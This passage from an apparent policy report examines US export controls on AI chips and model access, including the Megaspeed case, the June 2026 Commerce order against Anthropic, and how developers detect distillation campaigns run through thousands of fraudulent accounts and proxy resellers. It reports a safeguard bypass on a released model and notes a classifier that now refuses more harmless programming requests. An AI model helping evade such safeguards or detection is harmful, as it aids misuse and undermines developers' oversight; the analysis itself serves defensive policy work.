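A year later, a check on funding would have given much stronger grounds for concern. Megaspeed had imported about $2 billion worth of Nvidia hardware in six months, roughly 60 times its total assets at the end of 2023. Outsiders could not yet read the 2024 accounts, but a supplier could have asked for loan agreements and customer contracts, including the Apex agreement, before approving such large orders.

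The Apex agreement could have been an innocent explanation for at least part of the funding, because a large customer was paying in advance for capacity. As with Meranti, it would also have raised the question of whether the customer's control made Speedmatrix a restricted-country company. Neither point can be judged without the full contract terms, which are not public.

The presentation to investors showed a rendering of a Shanghai project as Megaspeed's largest facility, according to Engadget's *Bloomberg details web of Chinese AI companies with smuggled NVIDIA chips*. Megaspeed was supposed to run its chips in Southeast Asia, so it should have had to explain why it was advertising a data centre in China. Companies exaggerate when they raise money, and no public evidence shows that Nvidia saw the presentation in 2024. But a supplier can ask for such documents and compare them with what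 the customer has told it.

Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports that Nvidia's chief executive also learned of government investigations into Megaspeed "sometime in 2024". An investigation does not prove wrongdoing, but together with the size and funding of the orders, it gave Nvidia enough reason to hold new shipments until it had counted the chips already delivered. It is not known whether anyone at Nvidia connected these facts.

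### 2025

BIS's May 2025 red flags would have given mixed results for Megaspeed. The company was eight years old when it entered the business, so a seller that checked only its founding date would have cleared it. But its purchase history would have raised a red flag, showing no advanced chips before October 2022 and billions of dollars' worth afterwards.

The blocked inspections were the clearest warning, and it was recognisable at the time. A customer may have good reasons to keep visitors away from another company's machines, but it can usually let an independent auditor count them. Nvidia was right to stop selling. It might have had the same warning earlier if it had required inspections before making further deliveries in 2024.

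Inspections have limits too. HeadTopics reports that Nvidia visited Megaspeed's sites in Malaysia and found no diversion, but that is little evidence about sites in Indonesia. CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China* quotes Dan Traficonte, a specialist in US-China technology competition, as saying that Nvidia's tracking could be consistent with diversion if Megaspeed was sophisticated enough. A better test would have been to list the serial number of every chip delivered to the group through any server maker and account for each chip within a few days.

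Nvidia has since created the post of chief compliance officer and a board committee on export controls, and it plans to make overseas buyers run software that tracks the location of their chips. The software should help detect smuggling, but it would not have flagged the chips Alibaba rented, because they could have stayed in Malaysia the whole time.

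## Model access sold through affiliates and resellers

Alibaba's chip rentals from Megaspeed left evidence in the form of customs records, registered security and deposits worth billions of dollars. Buying access to a finished model leaves far less. A customer often needs only an email address and a payment card, and can open a second account the same day. A company turned away by one seller may be using the same model through another within an hour.

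Model access is also easy to split. Dividing a chip order among several data centres makes it harder to train a large model, but a company distilling a model loses almost nothing by dividing its questions among 1,000 accounts, since it can combine the answers afterwards. If regulators set a size threshold for model access, like the 12,000,000 TPP in the November 2026 remote-access rule, customers could easily stay under it.

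Another difference is that the answers themselves can cause harm. A cloud company can cut off a restricted customer's access to chips, but a developer can't take back answers a customer has already saved, such as training data for a rival or working code for a cyberattack.

### The law on selling model access

US export law has no general licence requirement for selling access to a model, but for almost two years it did control models themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduced the control, which covered the weights of certain advanced models that developers keep private. National Law Review describes it as a worldwide licence requirement, with a presumption of denial outside a short list of allied countries. A companion rule extended the control to models that foreign companies trained in facilities built around American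 chips.

BIS never enforced this framework, the AI Diffusion Rule, but its text stayed in the regulations until the November 2026 rule removed the control on model weights. According to Holland & Knight, the November rule also removed the companion rule.

The removal changes little for most resellers, because the control applied to sending model weights abroad, for example when a developer installed its model in a cloud company's Singapore data centre. Customers who query a model never receive its weights. Kevin Wolf, a former assistant secretary of commerce for export administration, told Fortune (2026) that "querying it through an API is not exporting the model." Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that BIS had taken the same view of cloud software in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in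 June 2026.

Congress has considered changing this. The Remote Access Security Act, which Representative Michael Lawler introduced in 2025, would let BIS regulate remote access to items under US export control. WilmerHale reported in mid-November 2026 that the bill had not become law. If it passed, BIS would presumably still have to decide which models and customers to cover. No rule or bill from autumn 2026 appears to require model developers to check who owns their customers.

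Sellers of model access still face some legal limits. US sanctions on blocked persons apply to model access as they do to chip rentals. A developer that rents chips abroad may also fall under the November 2026 rule if it supplies models to companies from restricted countries.

### The June 2026 letters

For a few weeks in June 2026, the Commerce Department treated model access as an export. On 9 June, Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities.

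On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving either model to any "foreign person" anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that he threatened civil and criminal penalties. The order was an "is-informed" letter, which BIS can use to impose a licence requirement on a single company without publishing a rule.

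Anthropic switched off both models for everyone because it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). On 26 June, Lutnick exempted named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5, according to Tech Policy Press. He withdrew the whole requirement on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

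DW reports that Anthropic agreed, among other things, to proactively look for and address security risks. Anthropic also published commitments to give officials early access to powerful models, share information about misuse, support joint research and work towards a common industry standard. None of these commitments concerns who owns its customers.

The order divided customers differently from the chip rules. According to the Harvard Law Review, "foreign person" includes anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful resident, as well as companies not incorporated in the United States. A London hospital therefore needed a licence to use the models. A Chinese group's Delaware subsidiary was not itself a foreign person, although some of its employees might have been. The headquarters test for chips would restrict the Delaware subsidiary but not the hospital.

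Checking nationality is even harder when people reach a model through other software. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that a company may have built the model into internal tools, sales platforms or automated agents. Some of these systems switch to the newest model automatically, so a company could unintentionally start sending foreign employees' questions to a controlled model. To comply with such an order without shutting down, a reseller needs to know which customers use which model and be able to cut off one model without the other.

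The legal basis for the letter was disputed. Commerce relied partly on its power to set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. It also cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in specific countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for concern, but notes that nobody had used these powers to restrict every foreign person. Commerce also did not explain in the letter how answering a question transfers controlled technology. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, but the order's withdrawal may mean that no court decides whether it was lawful.

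S&P Global (2026) reports that the head of BIS told Congress the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. A seller of model access therefore can't rely on a long public process for notice that the law is about to change.

The dispute affects customers such as Apex, the Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore that BIS put on the Entity List in November 2026. On the traditional view, the listing does not stop an American developer from selling Apex access to a model, unless the model's answer contains controlled technology. If access counts as an export, which was the premise of the June letter, the developer would need a licence. A cautious seller will refuse Apex until BIS clarifies whether access counts as an export.

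### The Singapore sales and three company policies

In July 2026, OpenAI and Google confirmed to the Financial Times that they had sold AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on the Pentagon's 1260H list, but the sales were lawful because US controls do not broadly cover the overseas subsidiaries of companies on the list (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI, Google Confirm AI Model Sales To Singapore Units*, 2026). Each developer therefore decides for itself which of these subsidiaries to serve.

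OpenAI blocks direct access from China but lets some Chinese-owned companies use its models in places where it can enforce its safeguards. But in June 2026, it suspended API access for users affiliated with Alibaba because it suspected distillation, and it reported the activity to the US government.

Google offers its AI services in markets including Singapore and Hong Kong, subject to its usage policies. It acknowledges that geographical restrictions alone won't stop sophisticated users. A Hong Kong company may be able to pay to use Google's models, but because BIS treats Hong Kong as part of China, someone would need a licence for the same company to rent a large block of chips in Malaysia.

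Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, citing national security. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that models distilled from American ones are unlikely to keep safeguards against uses such as bioweapons and cyberattacks. It also argues that distillation undermines chip controls by giving Chinese laboratories abilities they would otherwise need more computing power to develop.

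The case for OpenAI's approach is that a seller can easily monitor a subsidiary that buys in its own name, because the seller knows which group it belongs to, can add up its purchases, and can suspend it. A ban may push the same group towards false accounts, where the seller sees much less. The case for Anthropic's approach is that distillation can be hard to recognise until the customer has collected many answers, which a lawful account lets it do quickly.

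The events of 2026 are consistent with both arguments. OpenAI identified and suspended Alibaba-affiliated users, but only after serving them. Anthropic's ban did not keep out a large campaign that the company attributes to the same group. Neither case shows what the group would have done under the other company's policy. A seller that accepts Chinese-owned subsidiaries should at least put them in the enhanced tier, ask how they will use the model's answers, and limit their volume until their use matches their explanation.

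### Nearly 25,000 accounts

Anthropic described that campaign in a letter of 10 June 2026 to the leaders of the Senate Banking Committee. According to a Reuters report carried by Euronext, Anthropic said that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its AI laboratory, Qwen, had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges with Claude from 22 April to 5 June.

The averages are surprisingly low:

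- 28,800,000 ÷ 25,000 = 1,152 exchanges per account
- 1,152 ÷ 45 = about 26 exchanges per account per day
- 28,800,000 ÷ 45 = 640,000 exchanges per day in total, or more than seven every second.

A programmer using Claude at work can easily reach 26 exchanges in a morning, so a limit low enough to catch the average account in the campaign would also block a large share of honest customers. The total of 640,000 a day is far more suspicious, but the developer can see that total only after working out that the accounts belong together.

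Averages can hide large differences between accounts. If Anthropic had banned each account after only five days, about 2,800 would have been active at a time, each making about 230 exchanges a day. That is heavy use for a person but ordinary for a small company's software. Checks on single accounts would then have caught more of the campaign, but they would not have revealed its size.

The campaign was probably cheap compared with renting chips. If each answer was 1,000 tokens long (roughly 750 words), at $15 per million tokens, the answers would have cost about $432,000, not counting charges for the questions. Renting enough H100s to pass the remote-access threshold would cost about $13 million a year.

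Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment and does not appear to have answered publicly since. China's Commerce Ministry later rejected a similar American accusation against Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer. In a statement translated and summarised in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation was common in both countries.

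Anthropic's count of accounts and exchanges is probably reliable, since the requests went to its own model. Its claim that Alibaba was responsible is harder to assess. Anthropic competes with Qwen, supports tighter chip controls on China and wrote the letter shortly before a Senate hearing on AI. OpenAI decided that month to suspend Alibaba-affiliated users, which gives the accusation some support, but that decision concerned OpenAI's own models, and OpenAI described the distillation only as potential.

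### How a developer connects the accounts

Anthropic explained its methods more fully in February 2026, when it accused three other Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distillation. It said they had together made more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account.

The accounts were detectable mainly because of what they had in common. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent similar requests at coordinated times. Moonshot spread 3.4 million exchanges over only hundreds of accounts, an average of more than 3,400 each, but it mixed account types to make the connection less obvious. Anthropic says that metadata from the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

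The questions also followed patterns. One prompt in Anthropic's account asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete reasoning. Thousands of honest users might write something similar, but Anthropic became suspicious because variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all targeting the same narrow ability.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, the campaign's accounts moved almost half their traffic to it within 24 hours. A company that uses Claude in its own product may need longer to test a new model before switching, so a sudden switch by hundreds of accounts is another useful sign of such a campaign. The same switch by a single customer would be weak evidence, because some legitimate customers' software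 adopts the newest model automatically.

### Who knows the customer on each resale route

These methods work best when the developer has both the requests and the account records. Each resale route can separate the two in a different way.

| Route | Who knows the customer | What the developer usually sees | What the contract should require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sale | The developer | Account, payment and requests, subject to its privacy terms | Honest ownership details and no distillation |
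| Cloud marketplace | The cloud company | Usage totals, and sometimes more | The developer's ownership rules and a way to suspend one customer |
| Gateway | The gateway, often only by email address and card | One large account with mixed requests | A separate code for each user and limits on further resale |
| Enterprise reseller | The reseller | The client's name, or only the reseller's product | The client's ultimate parent and the intended use |
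| Unofficial seller | The seller, if anyone | Accounts in false or borrowed names | Nothing useful, because there is no contract with the developer |

Cloud marketplaces are the largest organised route for reselling model access. Anthropic sells Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds as well as directly. A Chinese-owned company that Anthropic would refuse could therefore apply for Claude through a cloud company that accepts it for other services. Unless Anthropic approves these customers itself, its ban on such companies depends on the cloud company's ownership check.

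A gateway usually knows less about its customers than a large cloud company does, because many customers are individuals or small software firms who never speak to a salesperson. Asking every customer for an ownership chart would be excessive. The gateway can instead ask companies where their ultimate parent is headquartered, check the answer when they spend more than a set amount, and refuse resale accounts it has not approved.

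A gateway can also attach a code to each request that stays the same for each user without revealing who the user is. Suppose a gateway forwards five million requests a day, and a campaign the size of Alibaba's makes up 640,000 of them. Without codes, the developer sees one account in which about 13% of the traffic looks suspicious, and may have to choose between tolerating it and cutting off everyone. If the requests carry codes, the developer can send the gateway the codes on the suspicious ones and ask it to investigate those users.

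An enterprise reseller might be an IT company that buys model access for its clients or builds the model into a product for them. It is often best placed to know what a client wants, because it installs the software and trains the client's staff. It should still ask who owns the client, since a Singapore bank and the Singapore arm of a Chinese AI laboratory can order the same coding assistant.

Unofficial sellers depend on hiding from the developer. Anthropic describes commercial "proxy services" that resell Claude through networks of fraudulent accounts spread across its API and third-party clouds. When Anthropic bans one account, the seller replaces it. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

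A buyer of this kind of access may know that the seller is unauthorised, or may just have found a cheap website. Anthropic's figures cover only the accounts it caught, so they do not show the size of the unofficial market or what share of it serves AI laboratories. Independent researchers could learn more by buying access from a sample of these sellers and recording their prices, the checks they made and how long the accounts kept working.

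When a campaign uses several routes, each company sees only part of it. A cloud company might notice that 50 accounts share a payment card, while the developer might notice matching prompts on its own API. Anthropic says it now shares technical indicators with other developers and cloud providers. Sharing indicators is more practical than sharing customer lists because a company can search its own records for an indicator without revealing anything about customers who do not match.

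### What each check catches

Some of these customers get past one kind of check easily and fail another.

| Check | Likely to catch | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Invented people, repeat accounts in one name, and customers the seller has already banned | People who lend or sell their identities, stolen accounts, and a subsidiary with genuine papers |
| Ownership | A restricted group that buys openly through a subsidiary | Employees with personal accounts, hidden control, and customers of an unofficial seller |
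| Usage monitoring | Coordinated accounts, repeated prompts, and a sudden change in use | Slow or varied collection, requests the seller cannot read, and harm from a single answer |

An ownership check would identify Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary if it bought access in its own name. It would do little against 25,000 accounts registered to supposed students and small businesses, because most would have no corporate owner to trace. Identity checks can make such accounts more expensive. If a stricter check added $20 to the price of each account, all 25,000 would cost another $500,000, which is more than the earlier estimate for the answers themselves.

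Anthropic has concentrated on the accounts that fraudsters exploit most, strengthening verification for educational users, security researchers and start-ups. It also uses an outside company, Persona, to check some customers' identity documents, although an Anthropic engineer quoted by Gizmodo said the latest change affected only a small subset of users. This is a sensible start, but fraudsters may move to other account types.

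Usage monitoring is the most useful of the three against distillation, because a distiller has to send many questions however it obtains its accounts. Monitoring works poorly when a single answer could be dangerous, so for those cases developers use classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers as they pass and block the dangerous ones.

A classifier that runs alongside the model can work without identifying the customer, so it also works for a reseller's customers. After the June order, Anthropic trained one that blocks, in more than 99% of cases, the technique Amazon reported, but more harmless programming requests are now refused than before. The classifier would do nothing against distillation, because nearly every question used in it is harmless.

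A customer's identity matters more when the developer removes safeguards from a model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to selected organisations because a security team may need answers that the public version refuses. A reseller should give access to a model like this only to customers the developer has approved by name. For the public version, a light identity check and good monitoring will often be enough.

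### Lost customers, privacy and open-weight models

Ownership bans turn away many customers who would have done no harm. Anthropic's policy, for example, excludes a Chinese retailer's Malaysian subsidiary that wants a model only to translate product descriptions, along with the laboratories. Limits on volume or purpose would let the developer keep more of these customers, but it would have to rely on its monitoring to detect when a customer started using the model for something else.

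Monitoring model use is also more intrusive than monitoring chips. A company that rents out chips can learn a lot from the number of machines and the hours they run. To recognise distillation, a developer has to compare what customers write, which may include a hospital's patient notes or a law firm's drafts. Automated systems can do most of this comparison and show staff only the accounts that match a pattern. Some customers will still insist that the developer keep no record of their requests, which leaves it with less evidence to connect their accounts.

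Nationality checks also don't show who a person works for. Refusing Chinese citizens would exclude students and engineers all over the world, yet miss a laboratory that hires people with other passports. Asking about a company's parent and how the company uses the model is fairer and more informative.

Customers who dislike these checks can instead download open-weight models and run them on their own machines without an account. According to National Law Review, Chinese models accounted for about 61% of the text that OpenRouter, a large gateway, processed in mid-2026. Alibaba's Qwen models had passed one billion downloads. Low prices probably explain much of this, but the June shutdown gave foreign companies another reason to want a model that the US government cannot shut off. France's President Macron warned at a G7 lunch that month that such shutdowns would hurt American AI companies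 as well as their customers.

When a customer leaves for an open-weight model, the developer loses the revenue and any chance of noticing misuse. The customer gives up less capability than it once would have. In July 2026, US government evaluators judged the Chinese model GLM-5.2 to be about as good overall as an American model released six months earlier, a gap that hardly matters to a retailer that wants translations.

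A rival laboratory, by contrast, wants to copy the abilities that open models still lack. Strict ownership checks are therefore easiest to justify for a developer's newest and most capable models. The developer could sell older models to the same Singapore subsidiary with lighter checks, since refusing would mostly send the customer to a free model of similar quality.

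## Legal authority and enforcement across borders

Developers can mostly choose which foreign subsidiaries may use their models, but companies that rent out advanced chips now have a legal duty to check their customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may struggle to enforce that duty. For years it advised that renting out computing power fell outside its rules, and many of the resellers it now wants to regulate have no office, staff or bank account in the United States.

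### What BIS used to advise

In 2008 a company asked BIS whether cloud computing was subject to the export regulations. BIS (2009) replied that providing computing capacity was not, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. A provider therefore did not have to ask about a customer's nationality. However, sending controlled software to a user was still an export, and an American provider could not knowingly help with missile projects in certain countries, or with chemical or biological weapons anywhere.

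The company had also said that it could not tell which machine each user was on. At the time, some computers could be exported without a licence only if nationals of five countries, including Iran and North Korea, had no access to them. BIS answered in 2009 that this condition did not apply to a cloud where nobody could tell access to one system from access to another. Under the November 2026 remote-access rule, by contrast, a data centre's inability to identify its customers creates a presumption against its supplier.

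According to The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS reaffirmed its position in 2014. The industry built its compliance systems around that position. BSA (2023) cited the old letters when it learned that BIS was considering limits on remote access. SIIA (2024), another software trade group, argued that providers cannot see what their customers do. But in the 2009 letter, BIS was advising one company on its particular facts, and it warned that different facts could lead to different obligations.

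### The change-of-use argument

BIS now argues that it is regulating the chips, not the service. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main law behind the regulations, defines an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. BIS relies on that definition to treat a switch to a Chinese tenant as an in-country transfer.

The wording of the Act gives this argument some support. The objection is that the data centre still has the chips and still uses them for the same purpose, renting them out. If a new tenant counted as a transfer, a large cloud company would make thousands of transfers a day, and the 2009 advice would have been wrong from the start. BIS avoids part of this difficulty by counting only a change from a permitted use to a prohibited one.

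BIS's authority is probably strongest over new shipments, because it has long restricted exports according to what the buyer will do with the goods. Its authority is harder to establish when a new tenant starts using chips that are already installed. It is weakest for the February 2027 licence deadline for existing operators, because those operators may not have made a transfer. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition such a licence would lift.

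BIS also weakened its case by supporting a bill to give it power over remote access, apparently on the premise that it needed new legislation. When the House debated the bill in January 2026, its sponsor, Michael Lawler, said that physical export controls "do not apply to remote access of items". This evidence is not decisive, because courts give little weight to what a later Congress thought an earlier law meant.

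A court may not rule on the question soon. Since the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, which helps challengers. But the 2018 Act exempts export controls from the usual procedure for challenging federal rules. A reseller is more likely to raise the argument as a defence to a penalty, after it has taken the risk of not complying.

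### The Remote Access Security Act

Lawler introduced the Remote Access Security Act in April 2025, after an earlier version passed the House in 2024 but went no further. The Foreign Affairs Committee approved the new bill 51–0. The House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026). The Lobby News' *Remote Access Security Act* shows that it then went to the Senate Banking Committee. It had not become law by mid-November, and it will lapse if it has not passed when the new Congress takes office on 3 January.

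The *Remote Access Security Act* (2026), a bill printed in the Congressional Record, defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a US-controlled item over a network from a different location, if the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The bill would let BIS require licences for such access and penalise companies that provided it without one. Civil liability could extend to negligence, but the standard for criminal liability would not change.

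The Act would give BIS clear authority to regulate the rental itself. BIS would no longer need to show that a new tenant amounts to a transfer, and its authority would cover resellers that had never imported a chip. The definition also includes chips in the United States, so BIS could close the gap that lets a company in Shanghai rent machines in Texas. One supporter told the House that the bill covered people from countries such as China, Russia and Iran, but the text refers only to "a foreign person", so BIS would have to decide which foreign persons to cover.

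The Act would leave several questions open, including how much computing power is too much, who in a chain of resellers must check whom, and what "headquartered" means. It also would not prove that BIS was right about rentals before 2026. An operator accused of breaking the 2023 rule could argue that Congress passed the Act because BIS had lacked the power until then.

### The annual defence bill

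Congress may act on remote access sooner through the annual defence bill. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported in July that Senator Jim Banks had added his chip export bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, to the Senate version. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reported that the House version, which passed 219–206 that month, had no comparable provisions.

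The White House has changed its position on the AI OVERWATCH Act. In January, its AI adviser, David Sacks, opposed the House version, but a committee approved it 42–2, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). By November, the White House had added provisions on Chinese access to chips in overseas data centres, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

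On 3 December, the last congressional leader whose consent was needed agreed to include the AI OVERWATCH Act and two other chip bills in the final package. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Senator David McCormick backed the remote-access language. McCormick also sponsors the Senate version of the Remote Access Security Act, which is not one of the three bills.

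Negotiators had not released the final text by early December, and descriptions of it differ. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a permanent ban on selling the most advanced chips to China and on remote access to them. Eastland describes a ban of at least 18 months on selling Nvidia's Blackwell-generation chips. The reports may refer to different drafts or different classes of chip. A reseller negotiating a long contract with a Chinese-owned customer should reserve the right to end it if Congress prohibits what BIS would now license.

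### Reaching a reseller abroad

Suppose a reseller in Kuala Lumpur, with Malaysian owners and no American presence, ignores its duty to check customers. BIS cannot search its office or seize its bank account, but it can control the supply of chips, and most of its useful powers come from that control.

Licence conditions are the most direct of these powers. Since November 2026, nearly every shipment of advanced chips to Malaysia has needed a licence unless the recipient has an American parent company. BIS can therefore grant the licence on condition that the reseller identifies its customers, keeps usage records and admits inspectors. It already requires customer checks as a condition of some chip sales to China. A reseller that bought all its chips before November 2026 has accepted no such conditions, and BIS will have little leverage over it until it wants more chips.

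Cutting off supply works slowly because a reseller with 4,000 installed chips can keep renting them out for years, although it will eventually need spare parts and newer models. BIS can stop shipments by refusing licences or by sending "is-informed" letters to individual suppliers. It can also put the reseller on the Entity List, which warns all other suppliers at once. A listing may also drive away banks and customers, including honest customers who then lose their service.

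American officials normally need the host government's consent to inspect a foreign company on site. Under an October 2022 policy, if a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which makes exports to it harder. After another 60 days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List. During a check, an inspector can count servers quickly but needs customer contracts and access logs to find out who uses them.

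BIS says that companies that broke the older remote-access test should disclose it voluntarily. Disclosure can halve the starting point for a civil penalty, which gives a company with assets in the United States a good reason to come forward. The Kuala Lumpur reseller has much less reason to do so, because it may never pay a penalty and would be giving BIS the evidence for a listing.

Criminal prosecution requires proof that the defendant acted wilfully, and the defendant usually has to be in an American court. Extradition treaties generally cover only conduct that is a crime in both countries. Very few countries criminalise renting computing power to a Chinese company, though almost all criminalise lying to a supplier.

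### Penalties and decided cases

A criminal violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. The maximum civil penalty for each violation is about $374,000 (the 2025 figure) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For remote access, it is not obvious what counts as the transaction. A reseller that unlawfully rents out 800 H100s for a year at $2 an hour each would charge about $14 million in rent. If the transaction is the rental, the maximum civil penalty is about $28 million. If it is the transfer of the chips, worth perhaps $30 million with their servers, the maximum is about $60 million.

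CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026) finds that penalties are rising while government training and outreach have slowed. Powers (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, also describes a Commerce Department that emphasises enforcement and engages less with industry. This combination is bad for small resellers, which have a complicated new duty and cannot easily afford legal advice about it.

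No published penalty appears to concern a company that rented out AI chips without checking its customers. The closest cases involve software.

SAP, a German software company, agreed in 2021 to pay more than $8 million after resellers in countries including Turkey and Malaysia supplied its products to Iranian users. About 2,360 people in Iran had also used its American cloud services. SAP's own auditors had warned for years that it did not check where users were connecting from. Because SAP disclosed the violations itself, cooperated and spent heavily on better controls, the Justice Department did not prosecute it.

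Microsoft paid about $3.3 million in 2023 over sales to users in Russia, Cuba, Iran and Syria. Many of the sales went through resellers that had not given Microsoft complete information about the final customers. Its screening also missed unlisted companies owned by blocked persons, as well as some names in Cyrillic or Chinese characters. A reseller of computing power could easily make the same mistakes.

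In July 2025, Cadence, an American maker of chip-design tools, agreed to a $140 million settlement over sales to a Chinese military university on the Entity List. The university was using another name, but some employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary knew who it was. The penalty was much larger than in the other two cases because this was a criminal matter and the company's own employees knew the customer's identity.

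In the SAP and Microsoft cases, the suppliers paid penalties for conduct further down the sales chain, but their resellers did not. Prosecutors do pursue intermediaries they can reach. In 2025, a Texas trader and his company pleaded guilty over a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips with falsified paperwork, but that case involved deliberate smuggling rather than careless customer checks. For now, losing its supplier is a greater risk to a careless foreign reseller than being fined.

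### What host countries enforce

Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, but it prosecutes people who lie to get around them. In February 2025 it charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had deceived server suppliers about where the equipment would end up. The offence carries up to 20 years in prison.

A signed statement of use can help enforcement across borders. If a Singapore customer states in writing that it will not give a Chinese group access and then provides it, local police may have a case. If the seller never asked, there may be no false statement to prosecute. But a reseller that truthfully tells its supplier it has not checked its customers has probably committed no offence in Singapore.

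Malaysia has gone further in tracking chips. Since July 2025, companies have had to notify the government at least 30 days before exporting or transhipping American AI chips, and Malaysia now plans to make data centres disclose their chip imports. Neither measure would show officials that a Chinese group was renting chips that stayed in Johor.

Indonesia and Thailand agreed in joint statements with the United States in 2025 to cooperate on export controls, but neither appears to require data centres to identify their foreign tenants. Brazil doesn't appear to require this either, and it has reason to object to its place on the list of five countries. A Brazilian law of April 2025 lets the government retaliate against unilateral trade measures that harm the country's competitiveness, but no public evidence suggests that Brazil has used it against the chip rule.

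The European Union's "blocking statute" forbids European companies from complying with certain American sanctions, mainly those on Cuba and Iran. It does not cover the American chip rules, so a data centre in Frankfurt is allowed to follow them. But no EU law requires it to, which matters for data protection.

### Privacy and discrimination law

EU data-protection law protects the names, addresses and passport details of a company's owners, though in most cases not the company's name. A business needs a legal ground for collecting these details. A duty under American law does not count as a "legal obligation", so the Frankfurt data centre would probably have to show that its legitimate interest in obtaining chips outweighs the owners' interest in privacy. That should be possible for a list of owners, but harder for passport scans that it sends to a chip supplier in California.

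EU law makes it harder to hand the file to the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), because a foreign authority's demand is not by itself sufficient grounds for transferring personal data unless an international agreement supports it. The data centre can reduce the problem by giving its supplier company names, parents and headquarters, and keeping personal documents in Frankfurt. Chinese law also bars companies from giving data stored in China to foreign law enforcement without official approval. A parent in Shenzhen may therefore have a valid legal reason for refusing to answer, but that would not help the American supplier.

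Discrimination law should rarely conflict with the headquarters test, which concerns where a company is run, not who works there. The risk comes from shortcuts such as refusing anyone with a Chinese name, which may break laws against racial discrimination and still miss a restricted group's Cayman subsidiary. General Motors agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 after US officials found that it had demanded unnecessary documents from some workers who were not US citizens as part of its export-control checks. That was an employment case, but a reseller could make the same error with customers' staff.

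### Options for supervising resellers

The simplest option is to rely on American licensing alone, which already exists, covers most of the world's best AI chips, and doesn't require any other government to agree. BIS can also tighten a condition as soon as it sees resellers getting around it.

The main drawback of strict licensing is that it gives the United States control over resellers only as long as they need American chips. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an article by a former congressman, reports that after Congress put satellites under military export rules in 1998, foreign manufacturers began marketing "ITAR-free" satellites with no American parts. It also reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier. Those shipments within China do not show that resellers in Malaysia are ready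 to switch, but strict licensing gives them a reason to consider it.

BIS lacks inspectors abroad who can demand records and courts there that can punish a reseller for refusing. Agreements between governments would provide both, and could also provide the legal basis for sending personal data to American officials. But host governments want data centres and the jobs they bring, and many do not want to choose between the United States and China. Malaysia signed a trade agreement in October 2025 that included a promise to align with American export controls, but such a promise does not give anyone the power to inspect a reseller's customer files. Negotiating such powers country by country could take years, and resellers could move to countries that had not signed.

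A register or licence for resellers would make their regulation more like that of banks. A reseller would have to name its owners, show how it checks customers and submit to examination, and it could lose its registration if its checks were poor. This would help honest small companies, because a supplier could trust an examined reseller without repeating all its checks. If only companies above the remote-access rule's threshold had to register, a company would need about $28 million of H100 equipment to reach it, at the price the fictional Meranti paid, so even the smallest could afford a modest fee.

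BIS cannot license a Malaysian business to trade, but it could make registration with a recognised supervisor a condition of receiving chips. Suppliers might then treat a certificate as proof that a customer is legitimate. Megaspeed was an official Nvidia partner, yet questions remained about who controlled it. The register's reliability would depend on its examiners, and few governments employ people who can interpret both a loan agreement and a cluster's access logs.

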